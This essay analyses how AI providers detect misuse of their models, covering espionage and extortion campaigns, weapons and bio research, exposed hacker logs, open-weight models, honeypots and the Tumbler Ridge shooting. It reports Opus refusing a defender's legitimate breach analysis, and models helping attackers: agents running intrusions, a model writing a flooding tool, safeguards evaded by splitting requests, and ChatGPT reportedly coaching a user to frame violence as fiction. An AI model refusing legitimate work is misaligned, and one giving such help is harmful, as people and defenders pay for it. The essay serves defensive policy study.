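Google Threat Intelligence Group found the attack code, worked with the tool's makers and may have prevented its use. It has high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it does not believe the model was Gemini. If the criminals used another company's model, that company may have had earlier evidence of the plan and missed it. They may instead have run a model on their own machines.

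According to SiliconANGLE's coverage of Google's September 2026 report, an alleged Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system for automating the early steps of a break-in. Google had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. The case suggests that a provider can sometimes notice a tool at the design stage, although the group may already have been attacking people by other means.

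### Weapons, surveillance and biology

The cases outside cybercrime look better for early warning. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political views. The work appeared to be by or for S2T, a commercial surveillance company. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the company had used its later stages against real people.

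Anthropic also describes six cases related to conventional weapons. Four involved the design of the weapons or their software, and two involved purchasing or intelligence. Governments and United Nations panels have historically investigated weapons programmes using recovered hardware and public sources. Investigators often recover hardware only after somebody has used the weapon, but an AI provider may see the software while engineers are still writing it.

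A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, so the ban did not end the programme.

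A Russian team began working on a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, one of the few start dates in the report. Anthropic's reporting period ended in August, so Anthropic stopped the project within about three and a half months. The team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. As far as Anthropic could see, the team had not used the swarm in combat.

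The five biological cases were even further from an attack. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application, which proposed work at a military research institute on changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more dangerous. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that was secretly giving AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the research continued.

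In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu that could help the virus adapt to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones. The other three cases concerned poxviruses, venoms and toxins. All five projects had plausible medical or scientific purposes, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. A government can learn from these cases that risky research is under way, but nobody can count them as five prevented attacks.

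Lead times differ mostly because some attacks need much more work than others after the AI model has helped. A rocket needs parts, assembly and test flights, and a virus experiment needs a laboratory, which can give a government months to act. An attacker inside a company's network, however, may need only one more command.

### Attacks that outsiders found first

Providers have also learned of misuse from other people's investigations, as OpenAI did with SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described publicly. The groups were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among other targets.

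OpenAI published a separate case that month about Korean-speaking users it had banned for trying to develop malware. Traces from their accounts overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. The overlap does not prove that the banned users carried out the attacks, or show whether they used ChatGPT before or after them.

ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends requests to Gemini, and Google could then examine it and disable the accounts behind it. Public reporting also led Anthropic to many accounts belonging to North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities. Anthropic judged that about 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job, so the discovery came after many employers had hired them.

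Tips sometimes come from other providers or from activists. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning user, which led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, helped Anthropic find another propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In both cases Anthropic held relevant records but needed someone else to point them out.

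### What the published cases leave out

Providers can publish only the cases they know about. An attacker who used Claude for a month, robbed five companies and was never noticed would not appear in the table. The published cases therefore make detection look more reliable than it is.

The selection of cases may also make warnings look later than they are. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. A campaign with stolen identity records and dozens of victims meets that standard, but an account that Anthropic banned after three requests for malware usually does not, even if the ban prevented an attack. Many of the 832 account bans in the study by Guru and colleagues may have prevented attacks this early, although the study does not cover what the account owners did next.

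The published cases are also few. OpenAI (2025) counted just over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 832, because a network may include many accounts. Both companies describe only a small part of their enforcement work in detail.

How an attacker uses the model also biases what the provider can see of the attack. When Claude Code carries out a break-in, the commands and their results show Anthropic which organisation the attacker has entered. If someone instead copies malware out of a chat and uses it elsewhere, Anthropic may never learn whether it hurt anyone. Campaigns run through agents are therefore more likely to appear in the reports with known victims than campaigns that used the model only for preparation.

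All eight published campaigns had already claimed a victim, which is strong evidence that providers often discover serious intrusions late. For the reasons above, however, this share is not an estimate of how often providers are too late. It does not show how many less serious intrusions they stopped in time.

### The dispute over providers' motives

Some security professionals dismiss the reports as advertising. A provider that reports catching Russian spies suggests to customers that its service is well guarded and that its model is powerful enough to attract spies.

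Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* accepts much of this objection. The research firm calls the reports marketing, designed to show that the provider detected the activity, stopped it and added new protections. Lack of trust is a major obstacle to selling AI to large companies, so providers have a commercial reason to look open.

Forrester still thinks security teams should read the reports, because only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use them. It also notes that security companies have long hidden their own breaches, a secrecy the industry had complained about for years. A team that ignores the reports because of who wrote them may miss a real change in attackers' methods.

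This reply is right about access, but a company that holds the only evidence may still give an incomplete account of it. Outsiders can check some of the claims. Anthropic publishes domain names and internet addresses that victims can look for in their own records, and parts of its cases match earlier work by Microsoft and by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists. The reports also contain admissions that a pure advertisement would leave out, such as the nine-month campaign and the safeguards that failed when a user repeated a request.

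The companies' reports omit the date of the first misuse in almost every case, so outsiders cannot check how long a provider took to notice an attacker. Providers may have good reasons for this, such as protecting victims or hiding detection methods from attackers, but they could publish the number of days between the first request, the ban and the first known break-in without naming anyone. Without these figures, the reports are good evidence that particular attacks happened but weak evidence about how well monitoring works.

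### Searching old logs for known attackers

A provider could measure its lead times by starting with attackers whom others have identified. Police, victims and security companies regularly publish attackers' email addresses, domains and IP addresses. The provider would search its records for these, find each attacker's earliest relevant request and compare the date of that request with the date of the first break-in.

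The search would show how much warning was possible. To find out how much warning the provider would have given, its staff would run the old records through the detector in their original order. For each day's records, the detector must use only information that was available by that day. Otherwise it might rely on a domain name that nobody knew was dangerous until a year later.

In an invented example, outside investigators have identified 40 attackers, and the provider finds 25 of them in its records. Fifteen of the 25 sent a relevant request before their first break-in, and the detector flagged six of those 15 in time. The provider therefore caught 40% of the attackers it could have caught early, but only 15% of all 40. It should publish both figures, because the lower one also counts attackers who never used its model or whom it could not recognise.

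The staff would also have to run the detector on ordinary accounts from the same period, since a detector that flags everybody would catch all fifteen. Human reviewers should not know which accounts belonged to attackers, because a question about hospital login pages looks much more sinister to someone who knows the hospital was later robbed.

Graziano did the first half of this test for malware by searching the Anubis and Cisco collections for files from campaigns that had since become public. Anthropic did something similar with the North Korean workers, using public reports to find matching accounts and then improving its tools for comparing known traces with activity on its platform. It did not publish how long those accounts had been active or whether it could have raised an alarm earlier.

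Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to research institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This shows that a provider can search its records on a large scale, but the search started from institutions Anthropic was already worried about rather than from people who later caused harm.

The test would still miss some attackers, because those who used stolen keys or throwaway addresses would be hard to match and a provider cannot search records it has deleted. Careless attackers are easier for both outsiders and the provider to identify, so the results would probably overstate how much warning careful attackers give.

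### Estimating the attackers nobody caught

Another test estimates the total number of attackers who used a provider's model, including those not on any list. The arithmetic is the same as biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch some more and see how many are marked.

As an invented example, suppose a provider has banned 200 attackers in a year. Incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a break-in, have separately identified 50 attackers who used the same provider's model. Ten attackers are on both lists.

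Ten out of 50 is 20%. If the responders' list is a fair sample of all the attackers, the provider has banned about 20% of them. The 200 bans are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 1,000:

estimated total = (200 × 50) / 10 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 240 different attackers, because ten of the 250 entries are duplicates. That would leave about 760 attackers unknown to both the provider and the responders.

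The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an attacker neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, a careless attacker who reuses an email address is easier for everybody to catch, and providers and responders exchange tips. These effects put more attackers on both lists, so the estimate is too low.

A successful ban can have the opposite effect. If it stops an attacker before he breaks into anything, no victim will call the incident responders, so he won't appear on their list. There will then be too few matches, and the estimate will be too high. This error grows as a provider gets better at stopping attacks early.

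| Attackers on both lists | Estimated total | Possible explanation if the true total is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | Bans keep many attackers from ever reaching a victim |
| 10 | 1,000 | The lists are independent |
| 20 | 500 | Careless attackers tend to end up on both lists |

Both effects could occur at once and partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the two lists alone. A third list, for example from the police, would help reveal some of the dependence. Analysts could also make separate estimates for criminals and state groups, since the two probably differ in how easily they are caught.

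Matching the lists would also be difficult. The North Korean group behind the fake job offers is also known as Famous Chollima, DEV#POPPER and UNC5342. If the provider uses one name and the responders use another, the same attacker may be counted as two, which raises the estimate.

Responders also have to know which attackers used the provider's model, and a hacked computer rarely shows this. If only 25 of their 50 attackers had used it, the other 25 could not have been on the provider's list, and the correct estimate would be 200 × 25 / 10, or 500 attackers on the platform. Including all 50 would double that estimate to 1,000.

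With so few matches, chance can also change the estimate. Seven matches would give an estimate of about 1,430, and 14 would give about 710. A provider would need much longer lists to tell with any confidence whether its detection was improving from year to year.

Even a perfect estimate could include attackers whom the provider banned long after their first break-in. To measure early warning, the provider would have to count only the attackers it found before they harmed anyone, which requires the dates missing from the table.

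## Attackers that providers cannot see

Every method described so far relies on a provider's own records, so it misses attackers who leave none. Other attackers leave partial records, which may still be useful for early warning if they show the provider who the target is, even when the attacker is unknown.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computers, the model's developer never receives his requests and has no account to ban. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that this loss of control is permanent, because people can go on copying a model once its files are public. They can often also undo its training to refuse harmful requests. But some people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, as APT28's malware did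 through Hugging Face. That company is then the provider and can see the requests.

Attackers who use resellers or stolen keys can hide their identity from a provider, but not their prompts. Even if the provider doesn't know who is paying a reseller, it can detect the misuse and ban the account, as Fishbein notes in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (2026). If the key was stolen, the provider also knows whose it was.

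When an attacker uses several providers, each has only part of the record. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a beginner who breached 14 companies with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If an attacker researches a target with one provider's model and breaks in with another's, the first provider sees only ambiguous early signs, and clear signs reach the second provider late.

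Some attacks need no AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of hackers' AI logs, describes an operator who hijacked other people's file-sharing programs to mine cryptocurrency on their computers. Many of the 814 programs on one of the operator's lists still had their default password. The operator constantly used AI to maintain servers, but the conversations that Talos recovered do not connect AI to the mining. A provider could therefore have had a long record of the operator's work that contained no trace of the attack.

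### Where evidence about AI attacks comes from

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources defenders can use to learn how capable AI is at hacking and how attackers use it, and examines which will last.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models' hacking skills | What a model can do in a simulated network | Models soon solve even the hardest tests, and real networks have defenders |
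| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | How good AI is at closely related work | Companies choose what to publish |
| Freely available AI hacking tools | The least that attackers have | Skilled attackers probably have better tools |
| Criminal forums and marketplaces | What criminals buy and discuss | Skilled attackers rarely share anything there |
| Investigations after attacks | Traces of AI in malware and in victims' records | Often unclear whether the attacker used AI |
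| Providers' logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Attackers can leave, and providers decide what to share |

The essay calls providers' logs the clearest source because they contain the attacker's requests to the AI, often with a lot of context. The other sources require more guesswork. For example, an investigator who finds activity too fast for a human in a victim's records may suspect an AI agent, but an attacker can fake or hide such signs.

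Most of the other sources are also too general or too late to warn a particular target. A test of hacking skills may show a government that it should prepare, but it doesn't identify an attacker. An investigation begins only after someone has become a victim, and the essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches the police. Forum posts occasionally give advance warning, as the advertisement for Goldig Miner did.

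The essay expects attackers to leave hosted models if any one of three conditions holds:

1. Open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective as hosted closed models, whose developers keep the files private. An open-weight model need not be as capable for this to happen, since an attacker can run a weaker model for longer or build better tools around it.
2. Safeguards become too restrictive for attackers to work with. The essay's example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with very strict ones.
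3. Most attacks turn out not to need the strongest models.

This is one author's judgement, and the essay gives no figures on how many attackers have already left. But its conditions are specific enough to check against what attackers use now.

### Logs that hackers left exposed

Some of the best evidence comes from prompt logs that some hackers accidentally exposed online. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep these logs on the user's computer. Cisco Talos collected exposed logs for its August 2026 study, which describes about ten operations in detail. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers mostly used closed models, and some seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts.

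The logs show how much of such attackers' activity a provider could see, and would stop seeing if they left its service. In two long sessions, a Chinese-speaking operator had an AI assistant carry out more than 4,200 actions, many of them to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. The operator usually gave a goal and an occasional hint, and the assistant chose the steps. Talos does not report whether any provider had noticed these users.

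Safeguards gave few of the hackers a reason to leave. Most persuaded the models to help without any sophisticated technique. In one case, a model began to resist an operator who was building a tool to flood other computers with traffic. By then, the model had already written the basic tool, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic.

One actor did leave, a Spanish speaker who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model resisted, the actor switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work quickly. The actor's AI agent then copied at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's provider would have seen the early requests, perhaps including the name of an app, but not the attack that followed.

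Talos's sample is good evidence that many hackers still used hosted models in 2026, but it cannot show what share of attackers did. The researchers gathered logs from computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they were likely to find mostly users of hosted models. They do not say how many logs they had. Their method also tends to catch careless people, and somebody careful enough to run a private model may also be careful enough not to expose its logs. A few of the users may not have been attackers, since one appeared to be a legitimate researcher looking for flaws in an authorised programme.

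Anthropic's September 2026 report bears on the third condition. In the misuse cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos-class, and that was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Those models were available for only part of the period, and their safeguards may have put attackers off. But attackers broke into government bodies and took data belonging to hundreds of companies without using them. Attackers like these would therefore not need Anthropic if an open-weight model matched its older models.

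### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's July study found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack on a company would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI to place a newer version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models.

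A few months can make a large difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing. Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

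Moonshot says it cut hacking data from the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the files, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published the files in November, about five months after the closed model came out.

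By then the best closed models had moved further ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a test of that difficulty in every completed run, although the testers had not planted a way in.

These tests exaggerate what an attacker loses by leaving a provider, because the testers had turned off the safeguards on OpenAI's models and on the American models they compared with Kimi K3. A real attacker has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse his requests, from a provider that may ban him, and a weaker model with neither problem.

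Open-weight models already compete well on price. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on the networks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 26 models on a single cybersecurity benchmark. The two best open-weight models scored at least as high as the two strongest closed ones if given enough turns to finish, and one of those open-weight models cost less than a tenth as much.

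The first condition therefore seems close to being met, at least for some tasks. However, AISI's figures are the advertised prices of hosted models, and a company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask. Attackers who want to keep their requests private have to pay more. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that people who run models on their own machines are usually limited to small ones, because large ones need too much hardware. The hardware requirement is a serious obstacle for a lone criminal but probably not for a state hacking group.

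Even if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays the same, providers will gradually see less. Suppose open-weight models remain five months behind, and a new closed model makes a type of attack possible. For five months, anyone who wants AI to carry out that attack has to use a closed model, where a provider can watch. After that, they can use an open-weight model in private. Providers would still see the newest attacks but could lose sight of older, more common ones.

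Commentators disagree about whether privately run models have already changed much. Lawfare argues that open-weight models have caught up enough to be extremely useful for attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model Anthropic had treated as too dangerous to release widely in April, and that more than a month later there was little public sign of harm. He revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious software flaws in October. He largely stands by his view that such models speed up existing trouble without suddenly raising risk, but admits he is nervous about it.

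Lambert's evidence is more about harm than visibility. It is rarely possible to tell from a break-in which model the attacker used, so many attackers could move to private models without any obvious change in the attacks.

### What stricter safeguards would change

A provider that tightens its safeguards may stop some attacks and lose sight of others. In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers use a lightly guarded model. The provider catches 30 of them in time, and the other 70 succeed. It then tightens its safeguards, and 60 attackers leave for private models. Of the 40 who stay, the provider catches 12, refusals stop another 14, and 14 succeed.

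If all 60 who left succeed, 74 attacks get through, which is more than before. If even six of them fail because their new model is weaker, the total falls to 68. In both cases the provider catches 12 attackers, down from 30. Stricter safeguards can therefore prevent more harm while producing fewer warnings.

No provider appears to have published how many attackers leave when safeguards tighten, so nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers. A refusal drove the Spanish-speaking actor to another model, but Talos does not say whether that model ran privately or on a company's servers.

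Malware authors faced a similar choice, and some moved to private scanners to keep their files from antivirus companies. They lost little, because private scanners run the same antivirus products. Attackers who leave a hosted model usually get a weaker one, which is the best reason to expect a smaller share of them to leave. But those who leave are harder to find again. Police could obtain the customer database of AVCheck, a private scanner, but if an attacker runs a model on their own computer, there is no operator whose records police could seize.

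Strict safeguards drive away defenders as well. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Opus to help analyse the evidence. Opus refused, so the company turned to an open-weight model. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this problem the "safety penalty".

Keeping safeguards loose so that attackers stay where a provider can watch them would make sense only if the provider could catch them before the model had given much help. In all eight of the Claude intrusion campaigns described earlier, the attackers had apparently breached somebody before Anthropic stopped them. On that record, loose safeguards would mostly give attackers a better model, and the warning would come only after the first victim had been breached.

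### Decoys and other substitutes

If more attackers move to private models, defenders will need other ways to observe them. One is a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks worth attacking but has no real users, so any visitor is at least a little suspicious.

Many people run open-weight models with a program called Ollama, and some leave it open to the internet without a password. Strangers can then use the model for free, and no provider can see what they do with it. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built a decoy that imitates an open Ollama server but runs no model. A basic version gives every visitor the same answers. A second version keeps track of each visitor and can reply to simple prompts, such as arithmetic questions.

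The researchers ran two copies of each version, one with a cloud company and one on a university network, for 84 days from 29 June 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were only attempts to find out what software or models the server had. About 56,000 others were requests to use a model. Most of these were trivial, such as multiplying seven by eight, and were probably meant to check that the server worked.

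Only 19 prompts were openly harmful, or about one in 3,000 requests to use a model. The published example is a request for a methamphetamine recipe. Visitors also made 501 requests to download models altered to stop them refusing, which suggests that a few wanted an unrestricted model on someone else's machine. Others attacked the server itself, for instance by trying to install cryptocurrency mining software.

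The totals do not give the number of attackers, because research companies that map the internet also contact such servers, and a single address sent one of the decoys more than 60,000 requests. HIVE-AI, a decoy that imitates five AI services, recorded 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, but its makers mainly wanted to test their system for analysing the traffic.

The security company GreyNoise observed a campaign that was more useful as a warning. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that GreyNoise's decoys recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. This campaign accounted for 80,469 of them, over 11 days and from two IP addresses. Somebody was looking for badly configured servers that would give access to commercial models, and kept the test questions harmless to avoid detection. GreyNoise thought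 the aim was to compile a list of targets for a larger operation. Owners of such servers could block the two addresses and fix their settings before the larger operation began.

None of these decoys revealed whom the visitors would have attacked with the models they were looking for. A decoy that can barely answer a question gives attackers no reason to describe their plans. Elzer and colleagues suggest putting a small real model behind a future version, which might keep visitors talking longer. Its operators would have to avoid helping with an actual attack. Attackers who run models on their own hardware would have no reason to visit a decoy.

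Defenders can also set up decoy systems, called honeypots. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes honeypots that draw information out of AI agents when they attack, and Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies should set traps for hackers' agents. These traps work whichever model the agent uses, but like marked files, they give a warning only once the attack has started.

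Some malware contains evidence of AI use. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Talos toolkit for finding and tracking malware with AI built in. Analysts could use this approach on a program like PromptLock, which sent nothing to a provider. It would probably help less with conventional malware written by a private model, since the finished program need not contain any AI.

Logs that hackers leave exposed can also reveal some of what providers cannot see. Talos could read how the Spanish-speaking actor worked with the uncensored model, while the first model's provider could not. But researchers can find such logs only when a hacker makes a mistake, and the actor had already copied the app's database by the time Talos had these.

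## Deciding whether to ban, watch, warn the target or call the police

Once a provider finds an account that looks dangerous, its staff can use one or more of the responses in this table, but each has its own risks.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it gives away or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The model's help with one step of the attack | The user learns what the model won't do, and can reword the request or try another model |
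| Ban the account | Further help through that account | The user learns that the provider has noticed, and the provider may lose sight of the user |
| Keep watching | Nothing directly, but later requests may reveal the target or the date | The user may get more help, or attack while the provider waits |
| Warn the target | The attack on that target, if the target can defend itself | The warning may accuse a harmless user, or get back to the attacker |
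| Refer the user to the police | The attack, if the police can find and stop the user | The police receive private conversations and may visit somebody harmless |

### Stopping the help or learning more

Suppose the provider in the hospital example bans the attacker an hour after the model repairs his fake login page. The ban doesn't alert the hospital to the page, and it shows the attacker that somebody has noticed him. He may then open another account, switch to an open-weight model or attack sooner than he had planned.

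According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, "happen directly between OpenAI and the user".

If the provider watches the account instead, it may see the attacker ask for help with his email to the staff and learn when he plans to send it. But he may attack others in the meantime. The extortionist who used Claude Code against 17 organisations in a month reached a new one about every two days. At that rate, leaving the account open for four days to identify the next target would have meant about two more victims. The delay would have been worthwhile only if the extra evidence protected more than two organisations that an immediate ban would have left exposed.

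A provider can also leave the account open while the model refuses any request that would help the attacker. A refusal is less likely to alarm the attacker than a ban, because models also refuse many harmless users. This works only if the model refuses reliably, and Claude did not when an Iranian actor split his work into small pieces. An attacker who gets only refusals also has little reason to keep using the account.

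For cyberattacks, the provider can often avoid the dilemma by preparing its warnings before the ban. Staff would save the records and list the targets and indicators, then contact the targets and close the account on the same day. Anthropic did something similar with the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. If an account already names a target, the provider usually has little reason to keep watching before warning that target.

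Violence is harder to handle than a cyberattack because someone whose former partner is planning to kill her has no defence as simple as blocking a web address. Banning the user also ends a conversation that might have calmed them down or directed them to help.

OpenAI has added some milder responses. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, but only if the family has linked their accounts. OpenAI's reviewers usually can't tell whether a teenager is writing a horror story or has access to a gun, but a parent may know.

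### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that her chats described gun violence. The system passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

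OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, although its staff had debated doing so. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. She wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports 27 injured.

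The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. The company then gave that account to the police as well.

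Unlike the cyber cases described earlier, this one has dates for both the detection and the harm. Software and then people flagged Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the attack, which left plenty of time to respond. The warning failed because it never reached anyone outside the company who could act on it.

It is less clear what the police would have done if OpenAI had decided to refer Van Rootselaar to them. They already knew her, because they had been to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. Officers who put all this together might have looked for weapons in the house, or they might have visited, found no plan and left.

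The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar learned from it that her chats had crossed a line, and it did not keep her off ChatGPT. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found she had discussed mass violence with the chatbot for months. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes two of the magazine's reports. In one, ChatGPT advised her to present mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its own safeguards. In the other, which quotes several unnamed sources, it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later suggested how to make it work better. If any of this happened on the second account, the ban did not stop the model from helping her.

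### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI changed its referral criteria between the ban and O'Leary's letter.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies a referral | "Credible and imminent planning" | "Imminent and credible risk" |
| A user who doesn't discuss the target, means and timing | Less likely to qualify | May still qualify |
| Difficult cases | No outside experts mentioned | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess them |
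| Van Rootselaar's first account | No referral | OpenAI would refer it |

The new criteria mainly shift the focus from planning to risk, so reviewers can take into account that a user may be dangerous without ever typing a plan into a chatbot.

OpenAI's public wording changed in a similar way. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in the online magazine Futurism). By April 2026, it said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

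The word "imminent" is still there, but the Tumbler Ridge attack was about eight months away when OpenAI banned the account. If the company would refer that account today, it must read the word loosely. Hindsight may also play a part, because someone who knows about the attack will find the early messages more alarming than a reviewer who read them among hundreds of other violent chats. O'Leary's assurance is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat the next such user.

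Her letter dates the changes to "the past several months", so OpenAI had probably made some of them before the shooting. She does not mention rechecking accounts OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold could start with its banned accounts, because reviewers have already judged them serious enough to ban and there are far fewer of them than there are users.

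O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use.

### The lawsuits and the Canadian bill

Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. McIntyre counts 41 lawsuits (*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty of them were filed in early September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

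The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, the company overruled reviewers who had recognised the danger, and more reviewers or better software would not have helped. OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the authorities.

The two sides also dispute whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books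 and video games.

The analogy with therapists is strongest when a user confides in the chatbot over a long period. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions before deciding whether to break confidence. OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger among a huge number of users, so a court that gave them the same duty would require them to act on weaker evidence.

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs should let outsiders compare what Van Rootselaar wrote before the ban with OpenAI's statement that it saw no credible and imminent plan.

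Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for intervening in crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety organisation, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. An important detail for referrals is whether a company must call somebody or only show the user a helpline number.

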